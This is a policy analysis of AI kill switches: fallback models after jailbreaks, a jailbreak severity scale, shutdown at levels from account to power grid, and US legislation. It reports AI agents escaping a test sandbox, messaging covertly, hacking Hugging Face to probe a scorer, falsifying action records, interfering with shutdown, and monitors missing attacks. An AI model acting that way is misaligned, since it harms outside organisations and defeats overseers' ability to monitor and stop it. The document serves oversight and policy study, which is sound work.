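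Automatic fallback avoids the halt, but it can leave the owner with work done partly by a weaker model than the one they chose. Suppose an agent running on Fable 5 is halfway through rewriting a payment system overnight when it opens a log that contains traces of an attack. The log triggers the classifier, and Opus takes over, perhaps for the rest of the task. In principle, a stranger could cause this deliberately by putting attack code where the agent will read it.

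The owner can at least check the weaker model's work if the provider discloses the switch. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that at launch Fable 5 degraded its answers about how to build powerful AI models, and that the visible fallback arrived only in the week of 11 June. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a complaint from Mike Famulare, a disease researcher, that the programming tool silently switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of almost every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". This is one user's account, but a silent switch could lead a researcher to blame Fable 5 for a poor answer, or trust the answer too much, without knowing that Opus wrote it.

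Fallbacks also make models harder to compare. Artificial Analysis counted the Opus answers in Fable 5's score, so that score reflects the service customers receive rather than the stronger model alone. Vals AI published one score with the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

The most serious weakness of a downgrade is that the model with the dangerous abilities is still running behind the classifier. The downgrade fails whenever the classifier misses a harmful request, while a shutdown doesn't depend on recognising one. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests at random. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. But Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which might expose repeated attempts, and an attack with many steps has to get past the classifier many times.

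Downgrading a model therefore works better against harms that take many successful requests than against harms that a single answer could enable. This is a good reason for wider safety margins in biology, where Anthropic fears misuse could be catastrophic.

### A score for jailbreaks

If a downgrade depends on classifiers, someone has to decide how serious it is when one fails. The common scale that Anthropic proposed in June would give low or high scores on its four criteria as follows:

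| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Even experts can work significantly faster |
| Breadth | It helps with one narrow task | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

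Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker obtains. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the technique could become a real problem.

Anthropic wants to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, it promises to start deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has opened a public programme where researchers can submit what they find in Fable 5.

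The June proposal doesn't explain how to combine the four scores. Suppose each runs from 1 to 5. One jailbreak scores 5 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, and 2 each for ease and discoverability. Another scores 1 each for gain and breadth and 5 each for ease and discoverability. Both total 12, so simply adding the scores would rank them as equally urgent, even though the second gives an attacker almost nothing new.

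The right weights also depend on who the attacker is. The scale rates a technique that takes great skill and many attempts as a small risk, which is correct for a casual criminal. A foreign intelligence service has skilled people and plenty of time, so for the threat Lutnick named in June, capability gain should count for much more than ease or discoverability.

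## Could a kill switch stop an agent that has escaped control?

A kill switch could probably stop an escaped agent that still runs on servers its developer or a cloud company controls, if somebody notices the escape in time. It would be much less useful against an agent that can move to other machines. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the easier kind to stop because the agents depended on models running inside OpenAI. OpenAI still took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents.

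*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that in ordinary cases of misuse or breakdown, a government can order the agent's owner to act. But if an agent has escaped control, its owner may not know that anything is wrong, or may no longer be able to stop it.

### Where to make the cut

Feldgoise and colleagues describe kill switches at many levels, from electrical equipment to software, and note that whoever can cut off a system at one level may not be its developer or owner. Cuts at each level can be narrow or broad. The table covers six levels in this way and draws partly on Colgan and colleagues' list of reasons for failure.

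| Level | Who holds the switch | Narrow cut | Broad cut | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The provider, or the customer for its own agents | One access key | All of a company's agents | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Model service | The developer or the cloud company | One job | Every user of the model | Someone else is running a copy |
| Network | Data centre operators, internet carriers and exchanges | One internet address | All of a site's connections | One route stays open |
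| Chip | The data centre's operator; under some proposals, a licensing body | One chip | Every chip of a given type | The agent can use other chips |
| Data centre | Its operator | One rack of servers | The whole site, including unrelated customers | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it |
| Power | The utility or grid operator | One site | Every customer on a power line | The site has backup generators |

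The least disruptive cut depends on the threat. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the provider can close the account or block the internet address. If an agent has left its test environment without its operator's knowledge, several companies may have to make broader cuts at the same time. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to find out where the incident comes from, which cut would end it with the least disruption, who can make that cut and how to check that it worked.

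In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen points out that an agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere online. If OpenAI cuts off the harness's access to its model, the harness can switch to one from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop the agent.

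A kill switch has a better chance of stopping the most dangerous agents, because few companies offer models strong enough to run them. If those companies warned each other quickly and cut the agent off, its harness would have to fall back on a weaker model, making the agent less capable. But they would need to recognise the agent when it came back under another customer's name.

An agent that copies the model's weights to other machines is harder to stop, because it no longer needs the developer's service. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before people detect it and order the shutdown. If the weights filled one terabyte, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in about 13 minutes. The agent would then need enough suitable chips to run them, and getting those unnoticed is harder.

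In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*. It said operators may also need to restrict the agent's network access and cut its link to the machines running the model. The Centre also recommends giving agents access only to what their tasks require, which limits the damage before anyone intervenes.

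Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that companies give each agent its own identity, so that they can withdraw one agent's permissions and leave the others running. In part of OpenAI's research environment, many agents shared credentials for an internal store of software packages, so OpenAI could not revoke one agent's access without affecting the rest.

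### Noticing the escape

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off so that the results would show the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but they used the software store to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

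METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

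METR's investigators, who included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and read material that outsiders rarely see. But they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their review did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the dates of discovery and containment below come from the company.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI discovered it | Containment |
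|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took over a German-language wiki | May | Unclear | Unclear |
| An agent opened Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | August | Unclear |
| Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store | 26 June | Alert on 27 June; OpenAI found the full compromise on 5 July | OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Began on 20 July; OpenAI shut down the last known copy of the model on 29 July |
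| Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | Alert the same day | Began within hours |

The delay in the Medicare case was at least six weeks. In the wiki case, agents used the wiki as a message board and imitated the username of one of its administrators. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about the takeover many months before it became public in September.

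OpenAI had several chances to act before the Hugging Face attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test that later produced the attack, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software store, and it rebuilt the store with new restrictions. Leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the importance of the messages between agents. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

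A faster switch would not have fixed this. OpenAI could have ended the test in June, but its staff chose not to. In July, it took nine days for anyone to learn that there was something to stop, and Control Room, which the company announced later, would have been no use until then. The attack had wound down long before that, after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine.

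Containment was also slow once OpenAI understood what had happened, even though the company was searching its own systems for its own models. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the attack. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then shut down another copy from the same family on 29 July.

Stopping the agents did not remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys from the earlier break-in and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. After an escape, the operator therefore has to replace credentials and rebuild machines as well as stop the agents.

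### Better alarms

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and their actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects the staff on call to pause the work if they can't establish within a further 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Without this rule, the team on 27 June needed a good reason to stop the test rather than to let it continue.

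OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the claim after learning exactly what to look for. Even an hour's delay can be too long. On 11 July, agents obtained Hugging Face credentials at 04:38 UTC and had shared them on the message board by 05:04. Stopping the agents an hour after the first credentials leaked would have prevented most of the attack, but not the sharing of those credentials. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if on-call staff do not respond.

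Anthropic's published results show that a monitor can miss many attacks. Axios reports that the company tested its monitoring of the older Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. An automatic stop triggered by that monitor would have missed half of the attacks every time. The tests were specially designed, so the figures do not give a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour.

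An agent may also falsify the record a monitor reads. METR found that agents had altered parts of the record of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, and the agents seem to have been trying to fool the test's scorer rather than the security team, but a false record can mislead a security team whatever its purpose. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that models have also interfered with shutdown in controlled tests.

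The same article describes Oren Perez's study *The Law of Stop*, which found no usable way to stop the system in roughly 80% of 1,213 AI incidents. In about four-fifths of those cases, legal authority was missing rather than technology. If Perez is right, better engineering alone would have helped in only about one in six of all the incidents he analysed.

### Chips that need permission to run

An agent that can break into servers might disable a stop command that depends on their software. Some researchers therefore want to put the control in the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid "operating license". Withholding the licence would cut off a system's computing power even if its operator refused to cooperate. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they would need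 strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

How fast such a switch works depends on how long each licence lasts. If chips renew their licences every 30 days, at dates spread evenly over the month, refusing renewal would take 15 days on average to stop a chip and 30 days to stop them all. One-hour licences would work much faster, but a fault at the licensing service could then halt every chip within an hour, including those in hospitals and banks. Hackers would also have a strong reason to attack the service. The Indian Express (2026) raises this concern about kill switches generally and reports that building them into chips could take years, because designers would have to avoid slowing the chips down.

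Other proposals would have chips report their location. For example, a server in a known place could send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometres from the server. Knowing that 1,000 chips are in a building in Malaysia could help a government enforce export rules, but it would not show whether an escaped agent was using any of them.

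Location reports and licences therefore seem better suited to denying computing power to a known buyer than to stopping an agent in an emergency. They would also not affect unmodified chips already in use, and the think tank accepts that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to put the controls in all of those chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has a more modest system called Sentry. Launched on 28 September, it is meant to monitor agents at the hardware level and quarantine those that leave their permitted boundaries, according to IT Brew. Sentry could help a data centre that wants to control its agents, but it could not help a government deal with an operator unwilling to do so.

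### Cutting the electricity

Cutting the power seems to be the only method that no software could resist. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping AI in a single building could be "trivially easy", for instance by pulling a plug. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut an escaped system's electricity fast enough. These claims can both be right, because Vermeer means the physical act, which is easy for someone in the building who wants to do it, while the Brown paper considers cases where officials must compel it from outside.

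The paper treats a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and the most costly. The first five are monitoring, voluntary disconnection, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown by the data centre's operator and a compulsory network cut. Officials would need to cut the power only if these had failed. That might happen because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because the agent had turned the company's own systems against it, or because people did not agree in time that they had lost control. A capable agent could cause several of these failures at once by deceiving or threatening the people in charge.

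Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in a middle-range scenario, with a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. They do not base their case on a catastrophe, in which officials might push legal obstacles aside. In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The developer has no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring does not reveal the attacks.

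Even here, the grid is not the obvious place to intervene. The data centre's operator could disconnect the firm's servers without turning off anyone else's. If the operator refused, the authors think the realistic route would run through the courts, and they call cutting power from the grid at best a weak backstop. They identify five ways in which an order could fail, including:

- **Location.** Officials may not know which building the agent is in. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so there are more places to look, and they are smaller and less conspicuous.
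- **Backup power.** Data centres can keep running without the grid.
- **Law and institutions.** It is unclear which authority could order the cut, on what grounds and how quickly.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. This has happened at least three times in Virginia. About 70 data centres left the grid in July 2024 after a high-voltage line failed, and about 40 did so in February 2025 after another line malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Christie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2026). Both times, the data centres switched to backup power automatically. Gottlieb writes in *Data Centers and Outages* that some data centres relied on backup power for several days after a substation fire in the summer of 2025.

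These events also show that an emergency cut to many large data centres at once could endanger their neighbours' electricity supply. Power plants' output must closely match demand, and each of the first two events suddenly removed up to 2,000 megawatts of demand. The grid operator, PJM Interconnection, coped, but one of its senior managers worried about what would happen if the loss were 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts.

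The US government already has some practice in moving data centres off the grid. On 18 May 2026 the Energy Department authorised PJM to make data centres run their backup generators as a last resort, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026). Spotlight PA (2026) reported that summer that the department had issued six such authorisations for PJM since May. The aim was to relieve the grid while the data centres kept working. To stop an agent, officials would also have to shut off the generators and batteries, which would require the operator's cooperation or people inside the building.

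### How to stop without breaking what depends on the model

A kill switch can do harm even when it works. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort scans by urgency, a bank uses it to check payments for fraud, and a phone company uses it to route traffic around faults. If the model stops, the hospital's urgent scans go back into the ordinary queue, the bank must either hold its payments or let them through unchecked, and the phone company may notice nothing until the next fault. The Indian Express also warns that an abrupt shutdown could open the way to cyberattacks, which is a particular risk if defenders rely on the stopped model.

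Stopping an agent partway through a task also leaves its earlier steps in place. Gulf News points out that if the agent has already sent a payment instruction, someone has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete and whether it can still be stopped.

A staged stop would reduce this damage. The provider could first block the agents from sending money, deleting data or changing settings, while still letting them read files and answer questions. Customers would then move urgent work to a backup and finish or reverse incomplete tasks before the provider shut down the model. During an attack, though, every extra minute helps the attacker. A sensible provider would stop the suspect agents at once and use the slower procedure for the rest, which is possible only if it can tell the two groups apart.

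The backup must not fail for the same reason as the model. A second product built on the same model would stop too, and a rival's model helps only if the stop does not cover it. For its most urgent work, a hospital might keep a simpler system on its own computers, or a written procedure and enough trained staff to follow it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends that organisations first list which important processes depend on which models. He expects smaller companies to be more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

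Few organisations seem ready to shut down a running agent. ITPro reports that in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to do so in real time. Kiteworks sells security products and so benefits from such a finding, but it had forecast a lower figure, 60%.

Good backups also make it easier to decide to shut a model down. Suppose a shutdown would cause $10 million of disruption but prevent $100 million of damage if the model has really escaped. On cost alone, the shutdown is worthwhile when the chance of a real escape is above 10%. If backups reduce the disruption to $1 million, that threshold falls to 1%. Early evidence of an escape is usually ambiguous, as it was at OpenAI on 27 June, so the lower threshold could determine whether anyone acts in time.

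### Which threats a switch can answer

A kill switch works best against an agent that runs on its developer's own servers and behaves in ways a monitor can recognise. The Hugging Face attack nearly fit this description, and it might not have happened if OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and investigated properly before restarting it. A switch also works well against a customer's agent that malfunctions, because the customer wants it to stop and can help find it.

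A kill switch works poorly when the agent runs on machines that its developer does not control, as in the Brown scenario, or when its software can switch from one company's model to another's. The agent can still be stopped in those cases, but several companies have to agree on what is happening and act at nearly the same time. A kill switch also works poorly against misbehaviour that resembles ordinary work. For example, an agent that slips a few subtle flaws into the software of the company using it may finish before anyone has a reason to stop it.

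A developer's switch cannot stop copies of a model that other people hold, and no switch can recover data an agent has already stolen. OpenAI began containment on 20 July, a week after its agents downloaded Hugging Face's private code.

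## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and under what rules?

The developer of a hosted model is usually best placed to shut it down, because it controls the servers and knows how they work. But the developer loses money and customers in a shutdown, and its staff may not recognise the danger, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June. This is the main argument for letting a government order one. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law allowing this. The most detailed bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create an emergency power with some sensible limits, but it fits poorly with the two events its sponsors cite to support it.

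### What developers have promised and done

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalty for ignoring them.

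In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners, although a company that stops alone may just lose customers to a less careful rival.

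Both companies did pause some work later that year, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The company then paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

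The August pauses had already happened when Senator Bernie Sanders's office claimed in early September that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to honour its promises to pause. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports the claim, which was too harsh given those pauses. OpenAI also later gave up a planned release.

But these pauses show the limits of relying on developers. Each followed an incident, and the companies decided what to stop and when to restart. By early December OpenAI was offering a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to vetted customers. Developers also seem less willing to act on a danger they dispute. In June Anthropic kept Fable 5 on sale while it argued with officials about how serious the jailbreak was.

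The companies have partly accepted this. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea of a government mechanism to slow the industry down. That week, Altman said OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". A rule that stopped every American developer at once would give OpenAI that time without letting its American rivals pull ahead.

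### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. A company must meet three conditions to be covered:

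- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes the system available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

A lawyer told TechTarget that few companies will reach the revenue threshold, so the bill should not affect ordinary businesses that build tools on someone else's model.

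Both money thresholds could exclude dangerous systems. The price of computing tends to fall, so a system that would cost $150 million to develop today would drop out of the bill's scope if prices halved, although it would be no less dangerous. The revenue test refers to income from "such technology". If that means all of a company's large systems combined, Anthropic and OpenAI qualify easily. If it means the particular system, a model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would not cover its developer for that model until 2027. The first reading is more sensible, but a company fighting an order would argue for the second. The Homeland Security Secretary could settle the matter, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

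### What companies would have to be able to do

The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Within 90 days, CISA would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to keep the ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The agency would have to consider a graduated approach when writing these rules. Before shutting a system down, a company might slow it, limit its computing power, disable one ability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The agency would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure such as power or water. It would only have to consider these matters, so the final rules could omit the graduated steps.

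The bill gives the agency 90 days to write the binding rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies might therefore have to build the switch three months before they receive official advice on how to do so.

### When the government could order a shutdown

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

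- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario and gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission.

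Events during red-teaming or other structured testing do not count. The bill defines red-teaming as deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its faults.

Only the second kind requires any harm, and the fourth is very broad. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make some software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. The agent has pursued a goal its operator did not intend, so on a literal reading this is a loss-of-control scenario. Nobody would expect Homeland Security to intervene, and the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident. But then the Secretary's judgment of what is proportionate would limit the power much more than the definition does.

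The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the bill would not give the department direct access to developers' servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check.

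| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| The company reports a covered incident | 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident |
| The company carries out an order | "As soon as practicable" |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers | Five days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
| The company asks a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |
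| The court decides | None |
| The order expires | None |

An appeal to the Secretary does not suspend the order. This makes sense in a real emergency, since a company could otherwise keep a dangerous system running by appealing. But a mistaken order could last a week before the Secretary had to respond, and much longer while the court considered it. The bill does not require the Secretary to show the company the evidence when issuing the order. The Secretary must report the reasons to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

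Even so, this is more protection than Anthropic had in June. The bill allows challenges in a named court, while export law exempts most of the Commerce Department's licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review.

### Are the fines large enough?

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. Either fine would require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. The maximum emergency fine would be less than a sixth of that daily revenue.

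If one model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, obeying a shutdown order would cost the company about $64 million a day in sales, while ignoring it would cost at most $20 million in fines. The company would lose less in profit than in sales, because it would save on computing costs, but the fine alone might not persuade it to comply. For the smallest company the bill covers, with revenue of $500 million a year, a $20 million fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue.

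The Secretary could also refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to order compliance. Executives who defied a judge would risk being held in contempt, a stronger threat than a $20 million fine to a company of Anthropic's size. But going to court takes time, and an emergency order is supposed to avoid delay. A fine set as a share of revenue would work better for companies of every size.

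### Would the bill have allowed the June order?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the text only weakly supports this claim.

The June order concerned a jailbreak, in which a model does what its user wants against its developer's wishes. The bill mostly describes systems that act against the people in charge of them. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses, and Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from a monitor. The goal of writing exploits came from the user, though the government's best argument would have been that it still counted as an unintended goal because Anthropic never meant Fable 5 to help with it. Amazon's researchers also found the technique in what looks like structured testing,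 which the bill excludes. Finally, the bill requires the Secretary to find that an incident has already occurred, but officials in June acted because they feared what might happen.

On a fair reading, the bill would not have authorized the June order, but it would not have prevented it either. The bill adds a section to the Homeland Security Act and leaves export law unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still have sent Anthropic the same letter. If Congress wants future shutdowns to go through a defined process, it would have to create that process and also bar shutdown orders under export law.

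The bill requires companies to be able to suspend a pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident or a violation of the law or the company's terms. This would have suited the June problem better than a shutdown. Officials could have identified the "fix this code" technique, and Anthropic could have blocked it while leaving the rest of Fable 5 running. However, outside an emergency order, the bill does not clearly oblige companies to suspend a pattern when the Secretary identifies one.

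### Would it reach the attack on Hugging Face?

The attack looks much more like what the bill describes. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers to pursue a goal their operator had not intended. But they were taking a cyber test at the time, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion for structured testing applied.

The government could reasonably reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of a controlled environment, which the bill requires for red-teaming. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI could argue that such testing need not be controlled. A judge might well side with the government, because OpenAI's reading would exempt some of the most dangerous escapes. It would still be better for Congress to say plainly that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

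The drafting date may explain the poor fit. The bill's published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and a week before OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents. The date also weakens the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The incident can't have shaped the text, though it may have hastened the bill's introduction.

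Even without the exclusion, the bill might not have stopped the attack, because it allows 15 days to report an incident. If the agents' takeover of OpenAI's software store in June counted as a covered incident, and OpenAI became aware of it with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due by 12 July, the second day of the attack. If the 15 days ran from 5 July, when OpenAI found the full compromise, the report would have been due by 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A 15-day limit may suit a careful account of what went wrong, but the government would need a first warning within hours to order anything useful.

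An order could have helped with containment, because officials could have checked for themselves whether any copies of the model were still running.

### Developers that only publish weights

The bill probably does not cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights. Such a developer doesn't operate the system for others, and a download is not obviously similar to a hosted service. It may also earn little money from a model it gives away. Lieu focuses instead on developers that keep their weights private, arguing in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill is urgent because advanced "closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies.

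When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how developers make weights available, so a later rule might try to cover open-weight developers. But no rule could make them recall copies that other people hold. The bill could be more useful against a cloud company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers. If the company earned $500 million a year from the model, the Secretary could order it to stop running it.

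### Other bills in Congress

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) compares several alternatives, which differ most in who decides that a system must stop.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would leave shutdown decisions to companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

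Thresholds like those in Lieu's bill would largely resolve Paul's question, because they exclude most makers of medical software. His underlying concern remains, because a doctor would still lose the prescription software if it runs on a large model that somebody shuts down. Kennedy's approach also does not fix the main weakness of voluntary pauses, since a legal duty to have a switch would not have made OpenAI's staff use it in June.

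The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Republican Mike Lawler of New York, covers organisations that have agents working in their networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that writes technical standards, would develop guidelines for finding agents, checking who built them, monitoring their actions and deciding which uses to accept. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) adds that the standards would cover shutting agents down. Such standards could help a hospital stop an agent on its own network without affecting anyone else's, but they would not let the government order a shutdown.

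The Frontier Act goes further than Lieu's bill in letting officials act before an incident occurs. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it in July. Independent organisations, licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, would assess developers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It is doubtful that the June jailbreak would have met this test, since the published evidence concerned a few simple or planted flaws.

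In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, want the strictest rules. They would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need government approval before deployment. This reverses the burden in Lieu's bill, under which officials would have to justify an order after release. Companies that broke the rules could be forcibly dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the proposal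 as unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### California's two attempts

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down fully before they began training it. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a set amount of computation. Developers would have held the switch, and the state's attorney general would have had to ask a court to intervene. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* therefore overstates officials' power when it calls the bill the most direct attempt to legislate a kill switch that governments could use. The duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so open-weight developers would not have had to shut down copies held by others.

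Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the $100 million threshold in Lieu's bill. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a kill switch.

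On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but generally cannot impose new duties on private companies without a law that authorizes it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can revoke the order.

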